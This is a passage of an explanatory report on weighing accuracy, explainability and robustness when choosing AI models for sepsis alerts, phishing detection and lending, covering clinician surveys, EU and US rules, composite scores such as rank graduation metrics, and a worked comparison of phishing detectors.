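Surveys of doctors often find strong support for explanations without asking what doctors would give up for them. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) questioned 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. But the explanations did not reliably protect participants from errors, as half of them trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested.

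Clinicians tend to rank explanations lower when they have to weigh them against other properties. In a questionnaire of 41 health professionals, reported in *Towards HCXAI* by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trusting a system. The respondents still wanted explanations to use in their own work.

Interviews suggest when explanations of a model's output are useful. A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open the explanation of a risk score only if the score disagreed with their own impression. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse saw less need to explain a suggested bed than a diagnosis of pneumonia that might be confused with another lung disease. Another nurse said that junior staff need explanations more than senior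 staff do. Clinicians will often disagree with a sepsis model whose alerts are mostly false, so they may often want explanations, though not for every score.

The kind of explanation matters too. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that, in clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the model's answer to change. The study compared types of explanation, so it cannot show how much accuracy either group would give up to get one. Most models do not supply the causal explanations that both groups valued, since neither SHAP values nor the curves of an additive model show what caused a patient's illness.

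Clinicians and AI experts also focus on different information. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output in their normal work. The clinicians largely left accountability to institutions and reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors.

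That finding is hard to reconcile with the Danish survey, in which the public's strongest wish was for physicians to remain responsible. According to Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, physicians already feel legally and professionally responsible. A hospital that follows the public's wish therefore has to give physicians the time, information and authority to overrule the model.

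### What security teams worry about

Security analysts make similar judgements about alerts, but in much larger numbers. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people and interviewed 21 from security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks. Participants confirmed that false alarms were very common and attributed many of them to harmless events that correctly matched a rule, such as an administrator's program behaving as an intruder's might. The researchers concluded that alarms should, among other things, be reliable, explainable and rich in context.

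A detector with higher benchmark accuracy might still raise alarms about legitimate activity, because only someone who knows the organisation can tell that the activity is legitimate. An explanation that names the program and the behaviour lets an analyst dismiss the alarm quickly. If a team handles 500 alarms a day and a good explanation saves one minute on each, the team saves more than eight hours of work a day. Part of an explanation's value to analysts can therefore be measured in staff time, which makes it easier to compare with accuracy than a patient's wish to understand.

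Neither the juries nor the Danish survey asked people to weigh resilience. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine-learning systems. The organisations worried most about data poisoning, and model theft was another common concern, whereas most robustness research on malware and phishing detectors tests evasion. Of the 28 organisations, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The interviews recorded what organisations feared, which may differ from the attacks they face, and took place before companies widely adopted language models.

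### What organisations deploy

Hospitals use both transparent and opaque models. *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models* (Yan and Tsaftaris, 2026) says that transparent models remain the standard for predicting clinical risk. But *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* notes that neural networks, boosted trees and random forests are also in clinical use. It cites a survey in which about 66% of US physicians reported using some form of machine learning in late 2024.

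These figures are weak evidence of what hospitals prefer. Hundreds of hospitals now run Epic's boosted trees instead of its old logistic regression, but Epic made that choice for them, and they could not inspect the old model's weights anyway. They may have valued a product that already worked with their record system more than accuracy or interpretability. To learn what a hospital would give up for a readable model, one would have to observe it choosing between two otherwise similar products.

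Yan and Tsaftaris show that an organisation can also use a black box during development and deploy a simpler model. They used records of 220,341 patients in Scotland to predict which people aged 50 or older would have a fall or related injury within a year. They trained a random forest and used SHAP values to decide which features to drop, transform or combine in a Cox model, a standard additive risk model. They measured performance with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order.

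With all 409 features, the redesigned Cox model reached 0.722, compared with 0.713 for the original, and had 129 parameters instead of 423. With a set of 59 features chosen beforehand, the gain was only 0.004. The main benefit was therefore a shorter model that was at least as accurate. Explanations are safer for redesigning a model than at the bedside, because developers can test each suggestion on data before anyone relies on it.

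### Whether proven accuracy can justify an opaque tool

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it works, and the mechanism of lithium is still uncertain. Theories about how treatments work have also often been wrong. London concludes that doctors can justifiably use an opaque tool if careful testing has shown it is accurate for a particular task.

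Nussberger and colleagues point to a risk in this analogy. A drug whose mechanism is unknown can have dangerous side effects when taken with other drugs, and opaque models may likewise interact, for example when one diagnoses patients and another decides who receives a scarce treatment. The researchers use legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for using answers first and hoping to understand them later.

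London's condition is hard for the sepsis score to meet. A tablet has the same composition in every hospital, but the first Epic model's performance varied widely between hospitals. Drug trials also measure whether patients get better, which an AUC does not show. London's argument could support an opaque sepsis model that a hospital has tested on its own patients and keeps monitoring, preferably with evidence that the alerts improve treatment. It does not support a model whose only evidence comes from the vendor's test sites.

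A phishing or malware detector is more like an antibiotic than aspirin because its targets adapt to it, so its owner has to keep testing it. London's argument still partly applies where an analyst can quickly check a suspicious file in a sandbox.

Hamilton Mann takes the opposite view in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, advising leaders to prioritise explainability where a wrong decision could cause serious harm, even if the model performs somewhat worse. The sepsis case shows the problem with making this a general rule. A hospital with 30,000 admissions a year, 3.3% of them involving sepsis, has about 990 cases. If the more readable model detected two percentage points fewer of those cases, it would miss about 20 more patients a year. High stakes make both errors and unexplained decisions more serious, so they don't determine whether performance or explainability should come first.

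### Whether rationing calls for more transparency than diagnosis

According to Fazelpour (2024) in *Disciplining deliberation*, Boris Babic and colleagues suggest that accuracy may take precedence in diagnosis, but that transparency should take priority when a system allocates scarce resources, because people who lose out have a claim to a fair procedure. On this view, some lost accuracy is "the price we pay for procedural fairness".

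A hospital can use the same sepsis score for diagnosis and for allocating scarce care. When the score prompts a nurse to examine a patient, the hospital should, on Babic and colleagues' view, prefer the more accurate model. If the hospital also uses the score to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed, it should, on the same view, prefer a model whose ranking it can explain to the patient who does not get the bed. A hospital should therefore reconsider its choice of model whenever staff start using the score for a new purpose.

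A phishing filter can treat a sender unfairly. A small business whose invoices are repeatedly quarantined has good reason to ask why, but a detailed answer would also help phishing gangs, who could send test messages and learn from the explanations how to evade the filter. The email service could instead have a person quickly review the case, which would make the procedure fairer without revealing the filter's rules.

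The public does not seem to share Babic and colleagues' view of rationing. Allocating donor kidneys is a textbook case of rationing, and 33 of the 36 jurors chose the unexplained system for it. Some thought it the fairest option because it would judge only the organ's suitability. In Nussberger and colleagues' experiments, scarcity slightly strengthened the preference for accuracy, but this effect disappeared in an extra experiment that did not tell participants how scarcity could vary. These results show that a hospital cannot assume patients want transparency most when resources are scarce, but they do not refute a moral argument, since a majority can overlook what it owes to those who lose out.

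Fazelpour's more basic criticism is that a trade-off between two properties of a model does not imply the same trade-off between the values people care about. Suppose an opaque model flags 80 of 100 sepsis cases and a readable one flags 75. If staff act in time on half of the opaque model's correct alerts and on 60% of the readable model's, the hospital treats 40 patients promptly with the opaque model and 45 with the less accurate, readable one. It is unclear whether readability changes behaviour that much, and the trials with clinicians described earlier suggest that explanations often help less than people hope. A hospital would have to measure how its own staff respond.

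Fazelpour also notes that a model predicts a measurable stand-in for what an institution cares about. Even a fully transparent rule for allocating beds would be unfair if it predicted, say, the cost of care instead of the need for it. A readable model makes such a mistake easier to notice, but patients also need to know that the rule exists and have someone they can object to.

### Whether the conflict disappears once the purpose is clear

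The philosophers Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that choosing between accuracy and interpretability need not involve moral values. They say a real trade-off requires two aims that cannot both be met, and a hard choice in which neither option is as good as the other in every relevant respect. They argue that once someone has specified where and why a model will be used, either one model satisfies both aims or one option is clearly better on grounds of knowledge alone. Rudin had already argued that the trade-off is largely a myth for structured data, and Grote and Buchholz extend the claim to medical images and scientific discovery.

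Specifying the purpose removes many apparent conflicts. If an additive model ties with a boosted ensemble on a hospital's own records, the hospital can have both predictive performance and accountability. In malware detection, the choice depends partly on how many attackers adapt. Without an attack, the restricted version of MalSets, which nobody can evade by adding features, scored 9.7 F1 points lower than the unrestricted version. When persistent attackers altered all their apps, it scored 8.1 points higher. If the scores changed in proportion to the share of attackers who adapt in this way, which is only roughly true, the restricted version would be better once that share passed about 55%.

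Some of the choice depends on values. Someone at the hospital has to decide how many extra false sepsis alerts are acceptable to catch one more case, and that decision can change which of two models counts as better. The hospital can use data to measure how often each error occurs, but not to determine how bad a missed case is compared with an exhausted nurse.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules in the EU or the US sets a rate of exchange between accuracy, explanation and robustness. The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating all three together, but it treats them as separate minimum requirements for "high-risk" systems:

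- Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions have to state its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people in charge have to be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, and override or stop it.
- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including measures against poisoning and evasion where relevant.

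A vendor therefore cannot use excellent accuracy to justify a system that nobody can oversee. But the Act does not require interpretable models, and a black box with good instructions and suitable tools for interpreting its output could comply. The articles also do not set a number for an appropriate level of accuracy.

Under the EU AI Act, a sepsis score sold in the EU would normally be high-risk because it is medical software that an outside body has to assess. A phishing or malware detector usually would not be, because the Act's recitals exclude components that serve only cybersecurity from the safety components that count as high-risk. The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 in listed areas such as recruitment, and from August 2027 in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing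 these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so buyers need to check which dates are in force.

In the US, NIST's voluntary risk management framework recognises that an organisation may face a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It says that measurements can show the extent of the trade-off but not how to resolve it. The organisation should decide that according to the context, openly and with reasons it can defend. Fazelpour notes that NIST's roadmap for the framework lists guidance on trade-offs as a topic for further work. In practice, a team choosing a malware detector would record which alternatives it considered and why it accepted the weaknesses of the one it chose.

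The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs the benefits of a medical device against its risks without a fixed formula. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency recommends that makers report performance for different groups of patients, explain how users will learn about the model's limits, plan for changes in the data, and address threats such as poisoning and evasion.

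US law favors transparent models in one respect. Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A readable model can meet that condition more easily. The sepsis score gains little from this, because the FDA's 2022 guidance lists, as an example of a regulated device, software that raises an alarm when it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis.

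Lending law goes further than any of these rules. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that US creditors must give specific reasons when they refuse someone a loan. Lenders must do this even if they use a more accurate model.

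## Measures that put accuracy, explainability and robustness on one scale

None of these rules specifies how much accuracy an organisation may trade for explainability or robustness, but a buyer comparing several models may still want one number for each model. The separate measurements have different units, which makes them hard to add up. AUC is a probability, resistance to attack depends on the size of the permitted change, and explainability may be just a count of the curves a person has to read.

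Suppose model A has an AUC of 0.85 and resists changes of up to 0.30 standard deviations per feature, while model B has an AUC of 0.90 and resists changes of up to 0.20. Adding the two numbers gives A 1.15 and B 1.10, so A ranks first. If the buyer instead measures the changes as a share of each feature's range, and every range is six standard deviations, the limits become 0.050 and 0.033. This change of unit alone puts B ahead, 0.933 to 0.900.

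Statisticians at the University of Pavia in Italy have tried to put accuracy, explainability and robustness on one scale by calculating all three with the same formula. A 2023 framework by researchers in Switzerland and Spain instead converts every measurement into a score from one to five.

### One formula for three comparisons

The Pavia formula comes from the study of inequality. To draw a Lorenz curve, an economist ranks people from poorest to richest and plots the running total of their incomes. According to *S.A.F.E. metrics for high quality artificial Intelligence in finance*, by Giudici, Babaei and Raffinetti, every measure in the family comes from comparing such curves.

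For a prediction model, outcomes take the place of incomes, and the calculation uses three running totals:

- The Lorenz curve adds up the actual outcomes from lowest to highest.
- The dual Lorenz curve adds them up from highest to lowest.
- The concordance curve adds them up in the order of the model's predictions, from lowest to highest.

If the model ranks every case correctly, the concordance curve coincides with the Lorenz curve. If it ranks them all backwards, the concordance curve coincides with the dual. Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues (2025), in *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data*, define a rank-graduation measure as

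1 − (area between concordance and Lorenz curves) / (area between dual and Lorenz curves)

Rank graduation accuracy (RGA) applies this formula to actual outcomes and predictions. Suppose a model gives five patients sepsis risks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the patients with risks of 0.3 and 0.8 develop sepsis. Counting sepsis as 1 and no sepsis as 0, the running totals are:

| Patients added | Lorenz | Concordance | Dual Lorenz |
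|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The gaps between the concordance and Lorenz columns add up to 2, and the gaps between the dual and Lorenz columns add up to 6. RGA is therefore 1 − 2/6, or 0.667. (Each gap has the same width on the graph, so the widths cancel.)

RGA equals AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, as the example shows. Two patients with sepsis and three without make six pairs. The model orders two of these pairs wrongly because it gives one sepsis patient a risk of 0.3, lower than the risk it gives two of the patients without sepsis. RGA also works for outcomes such as days in hospital, where a wrongly ordered pair counts for more when the two outcomes are further apart.

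Rank graduation robustness (RGR) compares the model's original predictions with those it makes after the input data are changed. In the calculation, the original predictions take the place of the outcomes, and the new predictions take the place of the original ones. Suppose errors in the records change the fourth patient's risk from 0.6 to 0.75 and the fifth patient's from 0.8 to 0.65, so the two swap places in the ranking. The ratio of the two areas is now 0.2 to 3.4, which gives an RGR of 0.94.

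RGA has fallen from 0.667 to 0.5, which is no better than chance. With an alert threshold of 0.7, the alert has also moved from a patient with sepsis to a patient without it. RGR can still look reassuring because it measures how much of the original ranking remains, whether or not that ranking was right.

Rank graduation explainability (RGE) compares a model's predictions before and after the removal of one or more features, for example by giving every patient the average value. A high RGE value has two opposite meanings in the literature. In *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a high value for a single feature means that the feature is important to the predictions. In the *API Reference* for safeai, a Python package for these measures, a high value means that the predictions hardly change when features are missing. The combined score uses the second meaning. Anyone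 comparing published RGE values has to check which meaning applies.

### From three curves to a compliance score

A single RGR value depends on how much the tester changed the data, and a single RGE value depends on how many features the tester removed. In a 2026 article, Paolo Giudici and Vasily Kolesnikov therefore repeated each measurement at increasing levels of severity and used the whole curve. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, describe the construction:

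- For accuracy, they sort the cases by predicted score, divide them into segments and subtract the segments' contributions to RGA one after another.
- For explainability, they remove more and more features, using a greedy search to choose the next one.
- For robustness, they swap the highest and lowest values of each feature, starting with a small share of the cases and ending with half at each end.

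With L points on each curve, the compliance score is

V = (1/L³) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ m(aᵢ, eⱼ, rₖ)

Here aᵢ, eⱼ and rₖ are points on the accuracy, explainability and robustness curves, and m is a mean of the three values. The calculation combines every point on each curve with every point on the other two. If m is the arithmetic mean, combining the points this way has no effect, because V is then the average of the three curves' average heights.

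Other means give different results. Suppose one model has values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another has 0.7 for all three:

| Mean | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric (cube root of the product) | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Quadratic (root of the average square) | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Lowest of the three | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The geometric mean lowers the score of a model with one serious weakness, while the quadratic mean raises the score of a model with outstanding strengths. Whoever chooses the mean is therefore deciding whether high accuracy can make up for poor robustness. The EU AI Act sets separate requirements for different properties, so scoring a model by its lowest value fits the Act better than any average does.

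Using the same formula also doesn't make equal differences equally important. For a logistic regression on lending data, Sokolov and colleagues found standard errors of 0.029 for RGA, 0.007 for RGR and 0.001 for RGE. A difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance for RGA but is about ten standard errors for RGE. An equal-weight average gives the two differences the same weight, which the formula doesn't justify.

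### What happened on German credit data

Sokolov and colleagues tested the score on a standard dataset of German loan applicants, with 20 features, 700 applicants for training and 300 for testing. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the calculations on 2,000 random samples of 300 applicants, drawn with replacement from the test set. The table gives the scores with 95% intervals. TOPSIS, a method from decision analysis, scores an option by its distances from an ideal case and a worst case.

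| How the curves are combined | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.631 [0.603, 0.661] | 0.672 [0.646, 0.700] |
| Geometric mean | 0.535 [0.492, 0.567] | 0.601 [0.567, 0.632] |
| Quadratic mean | 0.699 [0.678, 0.725] | 0.721 [0.701, 0.746] |
| TOPSIS | 0.380 [0.357, 0.406] | 0.415 [0.394, 0.438] |

The random forest scored higher with all four methods, but the scores themselves depend heavily on the method. Sokolov and colleagues suggest passing a model only if its whole interval is above a threshold, and failing it only if the whole interval is below. With a threshold of 0.65, the logistic regression would pass under the quadratic mean, fail under the geometric mean and remain undecided under the arithmetic mean. A regulator or customer who sets a threshold therefore also has to specify which mean to use.

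Sokolov and colleagues use "compliance" for a statistical composite, which could mislead a buyer. A score of 0.63 does not mean that a model meets 63% of any set of legal requirements. The European technical standard on accuracy and robustness is itself still under development, according to a guideline by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

The two models' scores can differ even though their arithmetic intervals overlap, because both were scored on the same 300 applicants and an easy sample would raise both scores together. For a simpler version of the score, the two models' results had a correlation of about 0.71. If the same correlation applies here, the difference of 0.041 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.06, and the random forest's lead is probably real. For a buyer comparing two models, the interval of the difference is more informative than two separate intervals.

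Errors in the three component measures are also correlated, because all three are calculated from the same applicants. For three equally uncertain measures with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + 2ρ times what it would be if they were independent. If ρ is 0.3, the interval should be 26% wider.

The sign of the correlation between explainability and robustness depended on how the researchers changed the data:

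| Change to the data | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | +0.535 | +0.471 |
| Swapped high and low values | −0.137 | −0.310 |

Each correlation in this table describes a single trained model across repeated samples of applicants. With random noise, the samples that gave a high explainability value also tended to give a high robustness value. This does not show whether explainable models are more robust, since a comparison of many different models could find a different relation.

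For the scores in the first table, ignoring these correlations made the intervals at most 3.1% too wide or 1.3% too narrow. But when Sokolov and colleagues multiplied the scores of the two models, as one might for a process that uses both, the interval was 23.6% too narrow. In simulations with a known true score, intervals that ignored the correlations contained that score in 80% to 99.8% of runs, depending on the scenario, instead of the intended 95%. Intervals from the full method contained it in 94% to 97% of runs.

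All these intervals reflect only the uncertainty from which applicants happened to be in the test set. They do not account for how results might change at a new hospital or with a new kind of phishing page.

### Random changes are a weak substitute for an attacker

Random noise and swapped values do not depend on the model. This matters in security because an attacker who can query the model chooses the changes that do the most damage.

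The difference grows with the number of features. Suppose a linear phishing detector has 48 features, each with a weight of 1. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 pushes some features up and others down, so the score typically moves by 0.3 × √48, or about 2. By the earlier formula for linear scores, an attacker who may change each feature by 0.3 can move the score by 0.3 × 48, or 14.4. A detector that keeps nearly the same ranking under noise could therefore still fail completely under attack.

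safeai can calculate RGR under several real attacks, including Square Attack and HopSkipJump, but uses random noise by default. With Square Attack, the horizontal axis of the robustness curve is the size of the permitted change. With HopSkipJump, it is the number of steps the attack may take. The areas under these two curves therefore have no common scale, although the same formula produced every point on them.

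The type of change used in a test can affect a score by more than the statistical uncertainty. In a second application, Sokolov and colleagues simulated a system that checks AI agents' actions before and after they happen. Replacing swapped values with random noise raised every compliance score by 1.1 to 3.4 times the width of its uncertainty interval. A vendor free to choose the test could raise its scores more this way than by improving the model.

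RGR also misses some failures because, like AUC, it depends only on the order of the predictions. If a change in the data halves every patient's predicted risk, RGR stays at a perfect 1. But with an alert threshold of 0.5, the model that gave risks of 0.1 to 0.8 would no longer raise any alerts. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* compared RGR with a measure based on the predicted values, using a model that predicted bank employees' salary growth. In a test that swapped the top and bottom 5% of values, RGR was 0.76 and the other measure was 0.04.

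Part of that gap comes from the scales. A random ranking gives an RGR of about 0.5, so 0.76 is only about halfway between a random ranking and an unchanged one. A buyer who assumes that a random ranking scores zero would think the model much more stable than it is.

The safeai source code has an option to multiply RGR by RGA, so that a stable but inaccurate model no longer gets a high robustness score. But if a buyer then averages the result with RGA, accuracy counts twice. For a phishing detector, accuracy under a stated attack is easier to interpret.

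### A model can rely on few features and still be unreadable

RGE depends only on the predictions a model makes with and without certain features. If a neural network always makes the same predictions as a logistic regression, with and without those features, both get the same RGE, although a person can follow only the logistic regression. Similarly, publishing the weights of Epic's first sepsis model would have let doctors check the formula but would not have changed the model's RGE.

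RGE can favour the model that is harder to understand. Suppose one model predicts risk from a single temperature reading and another averages three nearly identical readings from different devices. Without its only feature, the first model gives every patient the same risk and can no longer rank them. The second can lose a reading and still rank the patients almost as before. The second model gets a higher RGE because its features are redundant, even though it is no easier to understand.

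The redundancy is useful if a sensor fails, so RGE used in this way may measure resilience to missing data more than explainability. The single-feature version is more helpful to a buyer who wants to know which features matter most.

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, assess the explanation a user receives on four criteria: consistency (how much explanations vary between similar inputs), plausibility (how close they are to the truth), fidelity (how well they match the model's inner workings) and usefulness. RGE addresses none of these directly, because its calculation includes no explanation. Calzarossa, Giudici and Zieni (2025), in *An assessment framework for explainable AI with applications to cybersecurity*, compare explanation methods on models that detect phishing websites, looking for the method that is less complex and more robust.

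None of these measures replaces a trial with people, such as the one described earlier that tested whether explanations helped clinicians resist a biased model.

### A trust score with four pillars

*A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models* (Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues, 2023) includes accountability in its score. The framework converts each of up to 23 measurements of a model, its data and its documentation into a mark from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), averages the marks into four "pillars", and then averages the pillars.

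| Pillar | What counts towards it |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Underfitting and overfitting, the balance of classes in the training data, and differences in outcomes and error rates between a protected group and everyone else |
| Explainability | A preset mark for the type of algorithm, the size of the model, and the shares of strongly correlated and irrelevant features |
| Robustness | The quality of predictions across thresholds, and resistance to small changes in the input |
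| Accountability | How the developers split the data, handled missing values, normalised the features and limited overfitting, and how complete the model's factsheet is |

The explainability pillar comes closer to measuring readability than RGE does, since a small model of a simple type scores higher than a large network. But the framework's designers chose the algorithm scores in advance, using their own judgement, and a secret formula of a simple type would get the same score as a published one.

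The fairness pillar mixes overfitting with unequal treatment of groups, although a model can overfit without treating any group worse than another. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) introduces a newer measure from Pavia that directly checks whether prediction errors are concentrated in one group. In the paper's simulations, unequal group sizes could reverse which model appeared fairer, so such a measure needs a statistical test.

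The tests in the robustness pillar depend on the type of model. The method used to find the smallest input change that alters a prediction is different for tree ensembles than for neural networks. A random forest and a neural network that both have a robustness score of 3.5 were therefore scored on different tests, a problem the rank-graduation formula avoids.

The four pillars count equally by default, but anyone using the web application can change the weights and the rules for converting measurements into marks. This makes sense because organisations such as hospitals and banks have different priorities. But a vendor can also look for the settings that favour its own product, so a buyer should choose the settings before seeing the results.

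Huertas Celdran and colleagues demonstrated the framework on two models that detect cyberattacks on small internet-connected radio sensors. Both are support vector classifiers, which separate classes with a boundary that has as wide a margin as possible.

| | Accuracy | Fairness | Explainability | Robustness | Accountability | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.85 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
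| Model 2 | 0.87 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The more accurate model gets the lower trust score, but this is weak evidence of another trade-off. The models were tested on 888 and 391 cases, so the accuracy difference of two percentage points could be due to chance. The fairness marks are also not quite comparable, because Model 2's mark includes two between-group comparisons that Model 1's does not.

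Model 1 is at least as good as Model 2 on every pillar, so no choice of weights could put Model 2 ahead. Such cases are unusual. When each model is better on a different pillar, the winner depends on the weights, and the buyer learns more from the separate scores than from the total.

Other composite scores combine different properties. The Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* uses fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety, and has no pillar for accountability. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a reliability score that combines accuracy on familiar data, robustness to distribution shift, robustness to attack, calibration, and the ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. In tests of more than 500 models on three real-world datasets, improvements in these five properties were mostly independent. This is some evidence against a general conflict between them, and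 also a reason to report them separately, since a rise in the total could come from any one of them.

### What no test set can measure

The two attack detectors differ most in accountability, scoring 4.0 and 2.8, although both factsheets name the same author and give the same contact address. Model 1's developers had standardised the features and kept 20% of the data for testing, whereas Model 2's had left the features unchanged and kept 10%. These choices are matters of good technical practice and don't affect who has to answer if a detector misses an attack.

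The web application also makes the author and contact fields optional. A factsheet without them could lose marks for completeness, but high marks on the other four measurements can make up for the loss. With equal weights, a model with the best mark on those four and the worst mark for its factsheet would still score 4.2 out of 5 for accountability, even if the factsheet named nobody as responsible.

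Sokolov and colleagues propose a signed and dated certificate that records the model, the test data, the score with its interval, how the data were changed, and a retest date. In their example, the certificate expires after 90 days. An auditor could use it to repeat the test and detect later alterations. For a sepsis model, the certificate would also need to state the alert threshold and who chose it.

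But a certificate, like any other documentation, doesn't oblige anyone to answer for a model's failures. Suppose two hospitals run identical copies of a sepsis model on patients with identical records. At one, a contract requires the vendor to explain failures within a week and pay for the harm they cause, and a named doctor reviews complaints. The other has no such contract or reviewer. The hospitals differ greatly in accountability, but every measurement on a test set, whether AUC, RGR or the quality of the data split, gives the same result for both copies because it depends only on the model and the data.

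A test set cannot measure whether anyone has a duty to answer for the model, whether someone else can demand an answer, or what happens if the answer is inadequate. A buyer can check these by reading the contract, asking who has the authority to switch the model off, and finding out how the vendor handled its last serious complaint. It makes more sense to treat them as conditions of purchase than as a fourth number in an average, because in an average a few more points of accuracy could make up for having nobody to answer for the model.

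## Choosing between models: a worked comparison

A buyer who makes accountability a condition of purchase still has to choose among the models that meet it. This is possible without a composite score, in four steps:

1. Set minimum requirements and reject any model that fails one.
2. Discard every model that is off the Pareto front, meaning that some other candidate is at least as good on every property and better on at least one.
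3. Price the remaining differences by deciding how much of one kind of error is worth accepting to avoid another.
4. Check how far the assumptions can change before the choice does.

### A phishing detector in four steps

The table shows five phishing detectors that Rajhans and Khawarev tested. RI is their Robustness Index, measured here under Square Attack. Models labelled "hardened" had adversarial training.

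| Candidate | Clean accuracy | RI | Result of steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.857 | Not tested | Rejected |
| Random forest | 0.977 | 0.769 | Kept |
| Hardened random forest | 0.973 | 0.720 | Discarded |
| XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.372 | Kept |
| Hardened XGBoost | 0.980 | 0.755 | Kept |

Suppose the buyer requires a clean accuracy of at least 95% and a supplier who accepts contractual responsibility for missed attacks. The neural network misses the accuracy minimum. The hardened random forest meets it but is worse than the ordinary one on both measures. The buyer should settle the list of properties before this step, because adding one later can make a discarded model worth considering again.

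Pricing is simplest when all errors cost the same. If attackers manipulate a share q of all inputs, a model's expected accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · RI

Suppose one model leads by g on clean accuracy and the other leads by r on RI. The more robust model is better once q exceeds

g / (g + r)

In the study's main experiment, XGBoost beat the random forest by 0.004 on clean accuracy but trailed it by 0.431 on RI, so the random forest is better once q exceeds about 0.9%. Using the slightly different figures in the table, the threshold is 1.0%.

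Hardened XGBoost overtakes ordinary XGBoost when q reaches about 0.3%, and the random forest overtakes hardened XGBoost only when q reaches about 18%. A buyer who can harden XGBoost therefore has little reason to choose the random forest unless attacks are very common.

### How firm the break-even points are

XGBoost's lead of 0.4 percentage points in clean accuracy may be due to chance, since it would amount to only eight addresses in a test set of 2,000. If the true lead were zero, the random forest would be better as soon as any inputs were manipulated. If it were one point, the break-even share of manipulated inputs would rise to 2.3%. Either way, ordinary XGBoost is a poor choice when several percent of inputs are manipulated.

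The 18% figure is much less certain because it depends on a difference in RI of 0.014, or about four of the 300 addresses in the attack test. If the two models were equally robust, hardened XGBoost would be better at every q.

RI averages accuracy over a range of attack budgets that includes zero, so it counts some unattacked accuracy as accuracy under attack. A real attacker would probably use as much of the budget as needed. A buyer who expects this would do better to replace RI with accuracy at the largest budget, which can be far lower.

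The buyer also needs a realistic value for q. Only phishers have a reason to manipulate addresses, so if one address in 1,000 is phishing, q cannot exceed 0.1%. The formula would then favour ordinary XGBoost even if every phisher manipulated their addresses. However, the formula gives equal weight to missed phishing addresses and false alarms, although the first can lead to a stolen password and the second may only delay a newsletter.

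### When a missed attack costs more than a false alarm

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 addresses are phishing and that attackers have altered ten of those 100. Suppose also that each model's error rate is the same on legitimate addresses as on unaltered phishing addresses, and that it catches altered ones at the rate its RI gives.

| Model | False alarms | Missed phishing addresses |
|---|---|---|
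| XGBoost | 188 | 8.0 |
| Hardened XGBoost | 198 | 4.3 |
| Random forest | 228 | 4.4 |

If a missed attack is as bad as a false alarm, ordinary XGBoost is the best of the three models because it makes the fewest errors. Hardened XGBoost raises about ten more false alarms but misses 3.7 fewer attacks, so it is better if a missed attack is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. If hardening were unavailable, the random forest would be better than ordinary XGBoost if a missed attack were more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

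The random forest misses slightly more attacks and raises slightly more false alarms than hardened XGBoost, so it is the worse choice here however the two errors are weighted. If attackers altered all 100 phishing addresses, the random forest would miss 1.4 fewer but raise 30 more false alarms, so it would be worth choosing only if a missed attack did more harm than 21 false alarms. Most security teams would probably consider a stolen password much worse than three false alarms, so they can choose hardened XGBoost without agreeing on exactly how much worse.

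### Decision curves for a hospital

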